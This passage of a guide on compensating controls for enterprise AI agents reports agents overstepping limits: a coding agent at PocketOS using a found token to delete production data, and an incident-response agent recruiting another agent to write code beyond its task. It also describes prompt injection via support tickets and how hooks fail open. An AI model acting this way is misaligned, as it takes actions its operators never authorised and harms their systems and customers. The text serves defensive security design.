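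Customers could also copy the idea of writing the list in advance. Before anyone wants to buy a particular product, the security team can decide which controls an agent may lack, for which kinds of work and under what limits, and which controls it must always have. These decisions are much harder to make fairly once a department has chosen a vendor and announced a launch date. The list should also cover combinations of missing controls, because an agent that lacks both per-agent credentials and pre-execution enforcement can do harm that nobody can prevent or trace.

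Aviation's confidence about what happens next carries over less well to AI agents. Engineers know how an aircraft flies without weather radar, and they can draw on decades of failure records when they set a ten-day limit. Nobody has comparable records for a particular agent doing a particular company's work. The vendor may change the underlying model, and an attacker can choose the text that the agent reads. An agent may also look for a way around an obstacle, as Cursor did at PocketOS.

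A substitute for an agent control shouldn't depend on a forecast of how the agent will behave. It also needs more frequent review than the annual check in the card industry's rules. NERC's requirement to report material changes is a better guide. A new model, a new tool or a wider permission should prompt a new review of the substitute, even if the last one was a week ago.

Repair deadlines also need some caution, because they are much less certain for AI agents than for aircraft. The aircraft left the factory with a working radar, and an engineer can usually get a replacement, but an AI vendor may never have built the control the customer is waiting for.

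### Five questions for a proposed substitute

These rules, with some changes for agents, suggest five questions:

1. Which job of the missing control does the substitute restore: attribution, limitation, revocation, containment, or checking each call before it runs?
2. How strongly does it restore that job?
3. What does it depend on, and would it still work if the model made a mistake or the vendor's software failed?
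4. What proof is there that it works?
5. When does it end, and which changes would end it sooner?

The PCI DSS worksheet covers most of this. The main addition is the question of whether the substitute depends on the component it is supposed to guard. An independent assessor can approve such a substitute in good faith, and the problem is common with agents because many proposed safeguards are themselves instructions to a model.

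A customer shouldn't average the answers, because excellent proof doesn't help if the substitute restores the wrong job. If a substitute is good enough for one job but useless for the others, the customer can keep it and look for something else to cover the rest. The test helps organise the decision, but there is no evidence yet on whether companies that use it have fewer incidents.

### Impossible or just tedious

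The question about strength is the hardest to answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers a useful approach in its guide for companies that deploy agents, introduced in *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026). Zero trust is a security approach in which systems verify every request and designers assume that an attacker is already inside. The guide tells readers to ask whether a control makes an attack "impossible, or just tedious", as quoted in Hardt's reply, *Anthropic’s Zero Trust for AI Agents Sets the Right Test* (2026).

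Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (April 2026) argues that rate limits, unusual port numbers and login codes sent by text message are much less useful against an AI system that can keep trying, because they work partly by wearing an attacker out. Anthropic prefers to tie credentials to hardware, use tokens that expire, and remove network paths entirely.

Long-lived keys do badly by this standard. Anthropic warns that fixed API keys and shared service-account passwords are among the first things an attacker will find when using AI to search a company's code. According to *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), published by Pomerium, which sells access controls, Anthropic's guide treats API keys as a known gap even if the company rotates them (replaces them on a schedule). This is right, because a thief who finds a key on the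 first day of a 90-day rotation can use it for almost three months. Rotating a shared account's password also doesn't restore attribution or limitation.

Hardt likes Anthropic's question but argues that short-lived tokens, Anthropic's basic recommendation, fail it. Such tokens are usually bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. A shorter life gives a thief less time, but a stolen token still works until it expires. Hardt therefore puts short-lived tokens in the tedious category, whereas Anthropic had listed expiring tokens among the controls that hold up against a patient attacker.

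Hardt would replace the bearer token with a signature. The agent signs each request with a private key that cannot leave its machine. The receiving system checks the signature, so someone who copies a request cannot use it to make new ones. Hardt has an interest in this proposal, since he runs the identity company Hellō and wrote *AAuth Protocol* (2026), a draft specification for the system he recommends.

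Whether a short token lifetime is good enough depends on the attack. If a thief copies a token while the agent is using it, Hardt's objection holds, because ten minutes is plenty of time for software to do damage. But a short lifetime prevents attacks that use forgotten tokens. The PocketOS agent found a token that someone had left in a file, and if that token had expired ten minutes after its creation, the agent could not have used it later to delete anything.

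Signatures are limited too, because an attacker who takes control of the agent can have it sign requests without stealing its key. A malicious document can also trick the agent into signing a request, which is known as the confused deputy problem. Hardt is right that the attacker gets nothing reusable, but the attacker may already have used a signed request to move money.

A customer can combine the two methods. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* recommends tokens that expire when the task ends and that a thief cannot use without a separate key held by the harness. This protects against forgotten tokens and most stolen ones.

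Hardt's other complaint, which matters more for customers with a missing control, is that permission to use a payments tool is too broad. He thinks a useful permission would let an agent pay up to $3,000 to a named payee, once, before Friday. In his reading, Anthropic's guide treats the details of a call as input for software to screen, when they should be part of what the customer authorises. If the payments system enforced such a permission, it would serve much of the purpose of a pre-execution check, and a customer whose vendor has no such check could reasonably count it as a strong partial substitute.

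Howard (2026), in *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, challenges the premise that attackers have unlimited patience, because AI models cost money to run and criminals have budgets. He still thinks the question is "probably true enough" for now and calls it the most useful part of a guide he otherwise criticises for naming no authors and citing no sources. His point about cost is fair for small targets, but it gives little comfort to a company whose agent can move large sums, because a thief can afford to spend a lot on the attempt.

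A bigger limitation is that Anthropic's question is about attacks, while agents also make ordinary mistakes. Suppose a bank caps an agent's payments at €10,000 a day. The agent can still pay the wrong supplier, but it can't lose €50,000 in a day through that account. The customer should therefore name the exact harm before asking whether a control prevents it.

### A prompt instruction and a read-only role

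Suppose a company wants an agent to answer staff questions from its order database, but the vendor has no check that can block a change before it runs. A manager proposes adding a line to the prompt that tells the agent never to change data. A database administrator proposes giving the agent a login with a read-only role, which lets it look up records but not add, edit or delete them.

The prompt instruction is intended to restore limitation, but it gives the company no new way to trace the agent's actions, revoke its access or contain an attacker. It also depends on the model it is meant to restrain, and a similar instruction probably failed at PocketOS.

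Testing can't provide much proof either. If the agent obeys in all of 1,000 independent trials, the usual 95% confidence limit still allows a failure rate of about 0.3%, which could mean one or two failures a day at 500 calls a day. This estimate assumes that real requests resemble the trials, and an attacker will try to send ones that don't. A model update could also make the results out of date overnight. The instruction is not a compensating control, but it is worth including because it takes almost no effort to add and may prevent some accidents.

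The read-only role also restores limitation, and much more strongly. When the agent tries to delete an order, the database rejects the request because the login lacks permission, whether the model misunderstood the question or followed instructions in a malicious document. The check runs in the company's own database, so it doesn't depend on the vendor's harness. If only this agent uses the login, the company also gets attribution and can revoke the agent's database access separately.

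The administrator can test the role in an afternoon by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying every kind of change. Some settings called "read-only" are weaker than they sound. In the PostgreSQL database, for example, an administrator can make a user's sessions read-only by default, but the user can switch the default off. Removing the permission to write is much safer, but the administrator still has to look for stored functions that run with their owner's permissions, since the agent might be able to change data by calling one. The company must also check that the agent cannot reach another login. It should repeat these tests whenever someone changes the database's permissions or gives the agent a new tool.

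The role does not stop the agent from reading too much or passing on what it reads. If customer addresses are in the same database, the administrator should hide them from the role unless the agent needs them. This follows the rule in Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* to "grant the narrowest capability that still completes the task". The role is a good substitute here because answering questions requires no changes to the data. If the company later wants the agent to correct orders too, it will have to give the agent some permission to write and will again need a way to check each change before it happens.

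## Which parts of the missing control can the customer build itself?

A customer can build a substitute wherever the agent's requests pass through or reach a system the customer runs. The read-only database role is one example. If the agent acts only inside the vendor's own product, the customer has nowhere to build one.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (version 1.5, published 20 May 2026 and updated 5 June) advises organisations to ask outside suppliers for scoped API keys, per-agent identity tokens and logs of tool calls. If a supplier lacks them, the organisation should consider an alternative or in-house solution, or limit what it uses the agent for.

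### Substitutes for a per-agent credential

IMDA accepts that identity systems are not ready for agents. Most authorisation systems use fixed permissions, while an agent may need different ones from task to task. Most login systems assume a single individual, so they cope badly with an agent that works for several people or starts agents of its own. Until better standards exist, IMDA recommends that organisations:

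- give each agent a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically
- tie that identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent
- record whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular user
- issue and track all agent identities from one central system

Permissions should be narrow, expire after a set time or session, and not pass from one agent to another. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

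A customer can do most of this regardless of what the vendor supplies. It can keep the register, name an owner for each agent and set the permissions. The cryptographic identity is harder because the vendor's software has to hold and use the key.

The simplest substitute is a separate account for each deployment. If a vendor's support agent and invoice agent both reach the company's order system through one service account, the customer can create a second account and give each agent its own. Some vendors store only one set of connections for a whole workspace, in which case the customer may need a second tenant, a separate space in the vendor's service with its own users, settings and connections.

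Giving each deployment its own account lets the customer trace that deployment's actions, limit its access and revoke it. Anthropic runs its own incident-response agent under such an account, which is used for one job and belongs to no employee. But all tasks and users within a deployment still share the account, so the log won't show who asked for a particular change. The separation also fails if somebody leaves the old connection in place. The customer can check for this by running a test task and looking for activity in the old account's log.

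The customer can run a proxy that holds the real credential, so the agent never has it. The vendor's harness sends each request to this proxy with a login that works only there. The proxy checks whether the request is allowed, adds the real credential and forwards the request. Anthropic does this in remote sessions of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The agent runs in a temporary sandbox, and a proxy outside the sandbox adds the credentials for connected services. If PocketOS had kept its Railway token in such a proxy, Cursor could not have found it in a file. The customer can also cut off one agent by closing its route through the proxy, without waiting for a token to expire.

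The proxy doesn't improve the agent's choice of requests, and anyone who takes over the agent can use the proxy as the agent does. It also puts many valuable keys in one place. It must forward exactly the request it checked. Cloudflare points out that DPoP, a standard that binds a token to a key, covers a request's method and address but not its contents, so the signature alone would not reveal a changed amount. If the vendor hosts the agent, the customer also needs a setting for where the agent sends its requests, which a prebuilt connector may not have.

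Credential controls are easier to bypass on a developer's own computer. *Govern a coding agent*, documentation from Keycard, a company that sells credential tools, describes how to start a coding agent in a session that gives it short-lived credentials, such as a read-only database login. Keycard admits that this is "a guardrail rather than a boundary", because the developer can turn it off. It recommends putting important systems behind a layer that requires a Keycard credential, so that running an agent outside the session gives it no extra access.

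If the vendor can't use separate logins, a gateway that the customer runs may still be able to label each request with the agent's name, both for attribution and for use in the gateway's rules. But Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, warn that if the gateway accepts a name supplied by the agent's software, the agent is choosing its own identity. The gateway should identify the agent by something the agent can't choose, such as the connection's certificate or a separate address for each deployment. If all of a vendor's agents use the same connection and login, the gateway can't reliably tell them apart.

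When the customer can't place anything between the agent and its tools, it can still match entries in the vendor's log to entries in its own. Timestamps are a poor basis for matching, but a shared identifier makes it fairly reliable. For example, the workflow could write the vendor's conversation number into the reference field of each order. A fixed step should fill in that field, because a model might leave it blank or copy the wrong number. Cloudflare recommends including such identifiers in every log entry.

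Matching requires records from the vendor. Anthropic can stream every Cowork tool call to the customer's log system, with the parameters, the outcome and the user. But in July 2026 its formal audit logs did not include Cowork activity, so a customer that had not set up the stream would have had few vendor records to match.

Log matching doesn't block any actions, and weeks may pass before anyone checks the logs. As a quick test, the customer can pick ten recent changes in its own system and try to trace each one to the vendor's log. Any change without a matching entry needs an explanation, because an agent may be using a route nobody knew about.

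### Hooks and outside checks in the vendor's harness

For a missing pre-execution check, the substitute closest to the agent is a hook, a script or web service written by or for the customer that the harness calls at a set point, such as just before each tool call. The hook receives the tool's name and the details of the call, and can block the call. No other substitute receives as much information about what the agent is doing, but the customer can use a hook only if the vendor's product supports them.

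By default, hooks often fail open, meaning that a failed hook does not block the tool call. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference* for Claude Code, its coding agent, this happens when a hook times out or cannot start because its path is mistyped. It also normally happens when a script ends with exit code 1, the usual sign of failure on Unix systems, because the code for refusal is 2. Claude Code's ordinary permission rules then apply and may still stop the call. Recent versions have a setting that blocks the call when a hook fails. For firm prohibitions, Anthropic advises using the permission system instead, because one of the filters that decide when a hook runs is only best-effort.

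Cursor's *Hooks* documentation describes the same default and a similar setting to change it. In a forum thread, *beforeShellExecution hook*, a user reported that Cursor ran a command after the hook meant to block it returned malformed output. Cursor's staff agreed that failing open was the wrong default for security hooks.

In another thread, *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, a hook refused a command when the user tested it by hand but allowed it in real use. On Windows, Cursor had put an invisible character at the start of the hook's input. The script could not read the input, and its error handling allowed the command by default. A customer should therefore test a hook by getting the agent to attempt something forbidden.

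Hooks can work on vendor-hosted agents, but they don't cover everything the agent does. Cursor's cloud agents run hooks from the project's repository, but they sometimes begin with a few read-only turns in which no hooks run. A hook that protects a secret file could fail to stop the agent from reading it during those turns. Hooks written specifically for MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools, don't run in the cloud, but Cursor's general hook for all tools does.

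The clearest documented case of failing open is Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a service for building agents that run on Microsoft's servers. A customer can connect its own checking service to these agents, even though it does not host them. Before each tool call, Copilot Studio sends that service the user's message, recent chat history, the results of earlier tools, the proposed call with its values, and an identifier for the agent. The service can then block the call before it runs. In Microsoft's example, an agent is about to email a customer with a hidden copy to an outside address, and the service blocks the email.

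The service has one second to answer, and Microsoft tells developers that if it takes longer, the agent behaves as if the answer were "allow". Microsoft's guide for administrators is less clear. There, Microsoft describes a setting that blocks the request when the service is late or returns an error (the default is "allow"), but adds in a later note that the tool runs anyway after one second. Pangea, which sells such a service, says that Copilot Studio applies the administrator's setting. A customer should choose the blocking option and then test it with a service that waits two seconds before answering.

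One second is also too short to ask a person. The service can only allow or refuse the whole call, and Copilot Studio skips it for older "classic" agents.

### Why a check inside the agent's process is weak

A hook script often runs as a separate program, but the harness still controls whether it starts and how its answer is used. Many other checks are code inside the agent's own process. Oswal and Cadeddu, who are developing a separate control layer at Aurite AI, consider these structurally the weakest kind because a crash, a bad update or an intruder in that process affects both the check and the agent. The same team also changes both in the same release and under the same deadline, so it can easily loosen a rule that is holding up a launch. Outsiders also have little reason to trust a record that the agent's own software produced.

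Claude Code, for example, normally picks up changes to its hook settings automatically, so an agent with permission to edit the settings file could weaken its own check. Administrators can avoid this with centrally managed hooks, which a user's or project's settings cannot turn off.

Oswal and Cadeddu base their argument on design and report no measured outcomes, and their system runs only in a few private pilots. They also concede that checks inside the process are enough for an agent that has a small, fixed set of actions, stays in one trusted environment and never has to prove its behaviour to outsiders. Their argument is convincing for agents that can do almost anything.

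Their own design still depends on the agent's software to request permission from a separate service and follow the answer. A harness that skips this check could still act if it had a working login. The customer can close this gap by combining the permission service with a proxy that holds the credential, so that a harness that skips the check can't log in.

### A gateway for tool calls

A tool gateway receives each call before it reaches the tool. Because the gateway sits outside the harness, a fault in the harness doesn't disable it. The gateway can refuse a call, limit its parameters, or remove dangerous tools from the list the agent receives. In a case study for IMDA, the pharmaceutical company MSD says it is adding rule enforcement at its AI gateway before it allows more autonomous agents.

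Oswal and Cadeddu object that gateways work at the wrong level, since permission to reach the payments system doesn't determine which payments the agent may make. That objection holds for a gateway that checks only addresses. A gateway that can read the tool call can also check the payee and the amount, provided that the tool has clearly defined fields. If the tool accepts any command or database query, the gateway can check much less. It also can't control what a remote tool does next with its own access to other systems.

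For a vendor-hosted agent, the gateway covers only the tools the customer routes through it. Calls to tools built into the vendor's platform never reach it.

A gateway should fail closed, but then its outage stops every agent behind it. Oswal and Cadeddu accept this tradeoff and conclude that the gateway must be as reliable as the most important thing it governs. A gateway can also fail without anyone noticing. They found that one of their own components, meant to verify records, had verified none for fifty days while its status was "ready". The status was based on the absence of errors, and the component produced no errors because it was disconnected. A better check is for the customer to send a forbidden test call through the gateway every day and confirm that the gateway blocks it.

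### Limits in the system that the agent changes

As in Railway's case, the affected system is usually the best place for a hard limit. The customer can restrict the account's permissions, cap each payment, set a daily total or keep a list of approved payees. These limits work no matter who hosts the agent, as long as the action happens in a system the customer can configure.

The affected system still can't determine whether a payment belongs to the agent's task. Its limits also apply to a whole account, so programs that share the account share its daily total. An agent that finds another login is no longer subject to those limits. It therefore makes sense to create the separate account first.

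If a system doesn't offer the limit that the customer needs, as PocketOS found with Railway's tokens, a proxy can sometimes supply it. PocketOS could have kept its powerful token in a proxy that forwarded only requests about web domains. However, someone has to write the proxy's rules separately for each system and update them when the system's API changes.

### Restricting where the agent can send data

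An outbound allowlist limits which addresses the agent's runtime can contact. All traffic leaves through a proxy that the agent can't reconfigure, and the proxy drops any connection to an address not on the list. The allowlist also covers programs that the agent starts, which a tool gateway would miss. But the proxy usually can't read encrypted traffic, so it may record that the agent contacted a file-sharing service but not what the agent uploaded.

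Anthropic calls the allowlist the strongest control against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. That claim is reasonable for data theft, because a hijacked agent can't send data to destinations that aren't on the list. But the allowlist doesn't prevent a fraudulent payment through the company's own payments system, which has to be on the list.

Permitted destinations can also extend what an agent can do. In November 2025, Anthropic moved its incident-response agent to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and changed nothing else. The agent could read logs, post in Slack and draft documents. During an incident, it found the cause before any human arrived and used Slack to ask another agent, which could write code, for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live, and Anthropic now uses this kind of cooperation routinely. Still, an allowlist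 that included Slack would not have stopped the agent from obtaining a code change that way.

Cloudflare proposes a stricter version for agents that may read confidential data and contact outsiders, but should not contact outsiders after reading the data. When the agent requests protected data, the harness holds back the response until every enforcement point has removed outside destinations from the agent's permissions for the rest of the task. In Cloudflare's example, an agent that has read the company's ledgers can still post a summary to the finance channel but can no longer reach the payment processor. Cloudflare presents this as a reference design without test results and warns that a broad rule will also block harmless work.

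A customer can't put its own firewall around a vendor's servers, so a vendor-hosted agent needs an allowlist from the vendor, such as the one in Cowork's remote sessions. MSD uses a restriction that requires less help from the vendor. By default, it lets agents in third-party software act within that software's ecosystem but not across MSD's other data and systems. This keeps a faulty agent away from most of the company but leaves its actions inside the product unchecked.

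### Making deletions reversible

For deletions, the customer may be able to replace a check before the action with a delay after it. The agent gets permission to mark a record as deleted but not to erase it. A scheduled job erases the record a week later, under an account the agent can't use. This works with a vendor-hosted agent if the records are in the customer's own system. There is little published evidence on such delays for agents, and Railway's 48-hour hold on deleted volumes is the best example so far.

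The delay fails if the agent can also empty the bin or shorten the waiting period. Like Railway's hold, it doesn't prevent an outage, and somebody has to notice the mistake before the waiting period ends. The period must also comply with any legal duty to erase personal data. A customer can similarly hold each outgoing email for ten minutes.

If the agent never needs to delete anything, removing the delete action is better than delaying it. Anthropic lets administrators do this for a connector in Cowork, but warns that agents with a browser or a command line could still delete a production resource through those tools.

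### When correct checks combine badly

When a customer combines several of these measures and each check is correct on its own, the combination is also correct if every check can only allow or refuse an action. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) shows that the combination can be incorrect when a check can also change the action.

Besanson simulated a purchasing agent that had checks on its authority, budget and data quality. The simulation used real retail data with invented metadata and deliberate errors, and no AI model. When the data check found an unreliable unit cost, it could substitute a trusted one, which changed the value of the order. In one case, the correction raised an order from 31.06 to 40.02, above the spending cap of 35.54. When all three checks ran only once, on the original order, the authority check approved 31.06 and the agent then placed the order for 40.02.

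Across 30 runs, a single round of checks gave a materially different result from a full re-check an average of 207.5 times per run. In the run Besanson describes in detail, this happened in 239 of 10,164 decisions, and each time the single round had let through an order that broke a rule. When every check ran again on the corrected order, no order broke a rule in any of the 30 runs. Besanson deliberately placed the spending caps between the old and new values, so the counts show that the failure is possible but don't measure how often it happens in real companies.

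The sequence of corrections can also matter. Besanson added a second correction, which reduces the quantity of an order to fit the budget, and tried both sequences on 243 combinations of quantities, costs and budgets. In 86 of them, the outcome depended on which correction came first. If the budget correction runs first, it uses a price that the data check then changes.

The easiest remedy is to build checks that only allow or refuse requests. If a gateway has to rewrite requests, for instance to convert a currency or remove a recipient, every check should run again on the final version. Even then, two simultaneous purchases could both pass a check against the same remaining budget, a case Besanson leaves out. To prevent this, the budget system has to reserve the money as part of the check.

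Adding checks also does not catch an error that none of them can detect. In the simulation, wrong but plausible values got past all three. A refusal from any one check should be final, because combining the results into a score can override it. At one setting, a weighted score approved 48 of the 98 combinations in which at least one check had blocked or escalated the action.

### What the customer cannot restore from outside

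The customer can't build the parts of the control that must work inside the vendor's systems. Unless the vendor offers a hook or an outside check, the customer can't check actions the agent takes within the vendor's own product, because no request reaches the customer first. It can't reliably trace an action to the task and person behind it unless the vendor passes on an identifier. It can withdraw the agent's access to its own systems, but it can't stop the vendor's running process or take back what the agent has already read. It also can't isolate the agent from other agents on the vendor's servers. If the customer needs one of these protections, it has to keep the relevant work away from the agent or choose another product.

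| Missing job | Substitute | What it restores | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Separate account, gateway label or matched logs | Which deployment acted | Which task and person were behind the action, unless the vendor passes on an identifier |
| Limitation | Narrow permissions and caps in the affected system | Firm limits on what the account can do there | Actions inside the vendor's product; permitted actions that don't belong to the task |
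| Revocation | Disabling the separate account or closing its proxy route | A way to refuse new requests from one deployment | The vendor's running process and jobs that other systems have already accepted |
| Containment | Credential-holding proxy and outbound allowlist | Keys stay out of the agent's reach; fewer places to send data | Isolation on the vendor's servers; misuse of permitted destinations |
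| Pre-execution enforcement | Hook or outside check that blocks on failure, or a tool gateway | A check on the details of each call that takes that route | Other routes, built-in tools and harmful sequences of permitted calls |
| Pre-execution enforcement, for deletions only | Delayed erasure under another account | Time to undo a mistake | Outages in the meantime and mistakes that nobody notices |

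## How far should the agent's scope be narrowed?

If a customer can't rebuild a missing control, it can give the agent less to do, much as an airline keeps a plane with a broken weather radar away from storms. Deciding how much less is difficult because most limits also make the agent less useful.

In an invented example, a company uses a support agent that runs on the vendor's servers. The agent handles 400 tickets a day and issues about 100 refunds, averaging $40 each. It issues them through a service account that it shares with two other integrations, and that account can refund up to $2,000 at a time. The vendor offers neither a per-agent credential nor a check that can block a refund before it runs.

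### The separate limits

"Scope" sounds like one setting, but the company has at least eight to choose.

| Limit | Support agent as installed | A narrower setting |
|---|---|---|
| Data read | Every customer's record | Only the record of the customer who opened the ticket |
| Untrusted content | Ticket text, attachments and linked pages | Ticket text only |
| Actions | Reply, refund, edit records, close tickets | Reply, refund, close tickets |
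| Destinations | Any email address | The address already on the customer's account |
| Amount | $2,000 a refund | $100 a refund |
| Rate | About 600 calls an hour | 120 refunds a day |
| Users | Anyone who writes in | Customers who have logged in |
| Duration | No end date | A three-month trial |

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) separates analysis of what can reach the agent, such as a malicious instruction in an email, from analysis of what the agent can reach afterwards. Limits on users and untrusted content make an attack less likely, while limits on what the agent can reach reduce the damage whatever the cause, including an honest mistake. A support agent has to read messages from strangers, so the company can do little about what reaches it and must rely mainly on limiting what it can reach.

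### From $1.2 million an hour to $12,000 a day

OpenAI proposes three measures for comparing agents. The reachable surface is everything the agent can read, do or contact. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible after accounting for the controls that work. The maximum completed effect is the worst outcome the agent can produce before it needs another independent decision.

The support agent can access the customer records, outgoing email and the payment system, and it can do anything else the shared account can do for the other two integrations.

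At 600 calls an hour and $2,000 a refund, the agent could pay out $1.2 million in an hour, compared with $4,000 on a normal day. Another limit would probably stop it first, such as the balance in the payment account or a rule that a refund can't exceed the original purchase, but the company shouldn't count on a limit it hasn't tested.

Suppose the company uses the payment system to limit the agent to $100 a refund and 120 refunds a day. The agent can then pay out at most $12,000 a day. The cap interferes little with normal work, since the average refund is $40 and the agent issues about 100 a day. A person handles refunds over $100.

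The maximum completed effect may still exceed $12,000, because the cap resets at midnight without an independent decision. If nobody looks at the refunds for a week, the total could reach $84,000. Anthropic cites a Ponemon Institute report in which organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident, and 67 days at the full cap would cost $804,000. Somebody in finance would surely notice refunds at three times the usual level before then, but a careful thief might add only 20 refunds of $100 a day to the normal $4,000. That would come to $134,000 over the same period. The company therefore also needs a monthly limit and someone who regularly compares refunds with the usual pattern.

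The daily limit creates a smaller problem, because a faulty agent making 600 calls an hour would use up all 120 refunds in 12 minutes, and customers with genuine claims would have to wait until the next day. An hourly limit would help. The agent also needs its own account, or the other two integrations will use up part of the limit.

The cap also doesn't protect data, since the agent could put one customer's address in a reply to another without issuing a refund. OpenAI similarly says that when an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies, requiring approval before a reply goes out doesn't undo the agent's reading of sensitive data or close other routes by which that data might leave. The cap doesn't stop the agent from refusing a valid claim, editing the wrong record or promising a customer something the company won't honour either, and each of those needs its own limit.

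### Four questions before approval

Anthropic's security team asks four questions about each proposed agent: what untrusted content it takes in, what actions it can take and on whose behalf, how much damage it could do if it goes wrong, and what the team can observe. The missing controls make most of the answers worse.

| Question | Without a per-agent credential | Without pre-execution enforcement |
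|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | No change | Nothing outside the model checks a refund that a malicious ticket asks for |
| Actions, and on whose behalf | Everything the shared account can do; the payment log names only the account | Every action the login permits |
| Blast radius | Includes the other integrations' permissions | Depends entirely on limits in the affected systems |
| Observability | Staff can't easily tell the agent's refunds from the others | Staff see a bad refund only after it has gone out |

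An agent can do damage even when nobody attacks it, as when a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production data. Anthropic is therefore too optimistic when it says that if an agent takes in no untrusted content, the risk specific to agents is close to zero and the customer should move quickly.

Anthropic's own incident-response agent is another reason for caution. Before deployment, the team asked the four questions about it and got reassuring answers. The agent took in no untrusted content, because it read only Anthropic's own logs and internal Slack messages. It could create documents and post messages but not edit or delete anything. The worst outcome the team could think of was a few mildly sensitive log lines appearing in an already restricted Slack channel. Every action also went to the security team's monitoring system.

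None of these answers covered what happened after the model upgrade described earlier, when the agent asked a second agent to write a fix. Anthropic later read the agent's reasoning in the logs. The agent had noted that its assigned work was done and that no human had arrived, and had then considered fixing the problem itself.

Anthropic concludes that customers should limit what an agent can access and do, rather than rely on beliefs about what the current model is capable of. This is right, and it matters even more for a vendor-hosted agent, because the vendor may change the model without asking. Even if the support agent has never tried to issue a refund above $200, it still has permission to refund $2,000.

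The case only partly supports Anthropic's further claim that its controls worked. The original review had treated posting in Slack as a minor permission, but a message to an agent that can write code can get code written. Human code review, which belonged to a different process, kept the change out of production. A customer listing an agent's actions should therefore ask who or what reads its output, and what those readers can do. If the support agent can leave notes on a ticket and a billing agent acts on those notes, the support agent can indirectly change bills.

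This gets harder when another organisation runs the second agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, distinguishes three cases: one organisation governs the agents, several organisations run them under shared rules, or the agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. Anthropic could require a review because it governed both agents, but a company whose agent writes to a supplier's agent can't impose one on the supplier.

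### A ladder of permissions

An agent's permissions can be ranked in five levels. The verdicts in the table are judgements based on what each control does, because no published trial compares the levels.

| Rung | What the agent can do | Defensible without a per-agent credential? | Defensible without pre-execution enforcement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | Answer from general information only | Yes | Yes |
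| Read-only | Look up records | Only if the shared account is also read-only and the data isn't sensitive | Yes, if sensitive data is out of reach or can't leave |
| Draft-only | Prepare a reply or refund for a person to issue | Only if the shared account can't send or pay | Yes, with the same limits on data |
| Capped, reversible actions | Make small changes that staff can undo | No, until the agent has an account of its own | Yes, if the affected system enforces the cap |
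| Full action | Do anything the job might need | No | No, if any single action could do serious harm |

An agent's rung depends on what its login permits, regardless of what the company intends. Suppose the company decides that the support agent should only draft refunds and says so in the prompt. The agent is still on the top rung because the shared account can issue refunds of up to $2,000. The company can't remove that permission because the other two integrations need it. The missing credential makes the agent hard to trace and can also prevent the company from using the lower rungs at all, which is a strong reason to set up a separate account before changing anything else.

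If the company can't get a separate account, the agent shouldn't have access to the payment system. It could still answer general questions about delivery times and returns, or write drafts in a tool that isn't connected to payments.

The missing pre-execution check is less of an obstacle when the agent's scope is narrow, because its permissions already rule out most of the actions the check would need to stop. OpenAI gives the example of a coding agent that may propose a fix but not merge it into the main code. Anthropic similarly recommends that an email agent with web search create drafts by default, with a person reviewing them before anything goes outside the company.

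Refunds don't fit neatly on the fourth rung. OpenAI lists sending funds among the actions that may be difficult to reverse, and once money has reached a customer's card, the company can usually only ask for it back. The $100 cap keeps each mistake small enough to tolerate but doesn't make it reversible. A store credit that becomes usable after 24 hours would fit better, because staff could cancel it before then. But some customers will have a legal right to their money back, so credit can't replace every refund.

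### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

The ladder describes how much an agent can do, but some permissions are much more dangerous together than apart. The best-known combination, which Willison (2025) named in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally.

A support agent by default reads messages from outsiders, has access to the customer records its work requires, and can reply to whoever wrote in. An attacker could open a ticket containing an instruction to look up another customer and include that person's address in the reply. The model may treat this as part of its task and send the attacker the address, using only legitimate permissions. This theft would fail if the agent lacked any one of the three capabilities.

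Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond data theft. Until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state (for example, by editing a record or making a payment) or communicate externally

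An agent that needs all three shouldn't operate autonomously. At a minimum it needs human approval or another reliable check.

Meta gives an example of each permitted pair. A travel assistant may read the web and hold a customer's private details if a person confirms every booking and payment. A research assistant may browse the web and fill in forms if it runs in a sandbox with no private data beyond the user's request. An internal coding agent may change production systems if the company limits its inputs to material from trusted authors.

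Meta also allows an agent to switch pairs partway through a session. For example, it might begin on the open web and then gain access to internal systems once the harness has permanently cut off its outside communication. But a vendor without pre-execution enforcement may have no way to enforce the switch, so its customers are safer choosing one fixed pair.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, liked that the rule covers harmful actions as well as leaks. He objected to Meta's diagram, which marked every pair of properties as "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted content and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers access to any system that matters, so an agent without it could change only things like a test environment. Meta then changed the label to "lower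 risk".

This reply preserves the rule but makes it harder to apply, because the customer has to decide which systems matter, and that was much of the original problem. In the support agent's case the decision is easy, since a payment system obviously matters.

Because the rule applies only "within a session", an agent with persistent memory can leak data between sessions even if each session obeys the rule. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives an example in which an agent retrieves one user's private budget and later reveals it to a different user in a new session. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that malicious instructions can also persist in memory and reappear later. The company should therefore turn off the support agent's memory or keep it separate for each customer.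 If it can do neither, it should treat all the sessions as one.

Meta itself says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. The rule also doesn't account for amounts, so it treats an agent that can refund $5 the same as one that can refund $2,000. It is useful for spotting a dangerous design, but the company still needs the caps.

### Why a filter doesn't solve the problem

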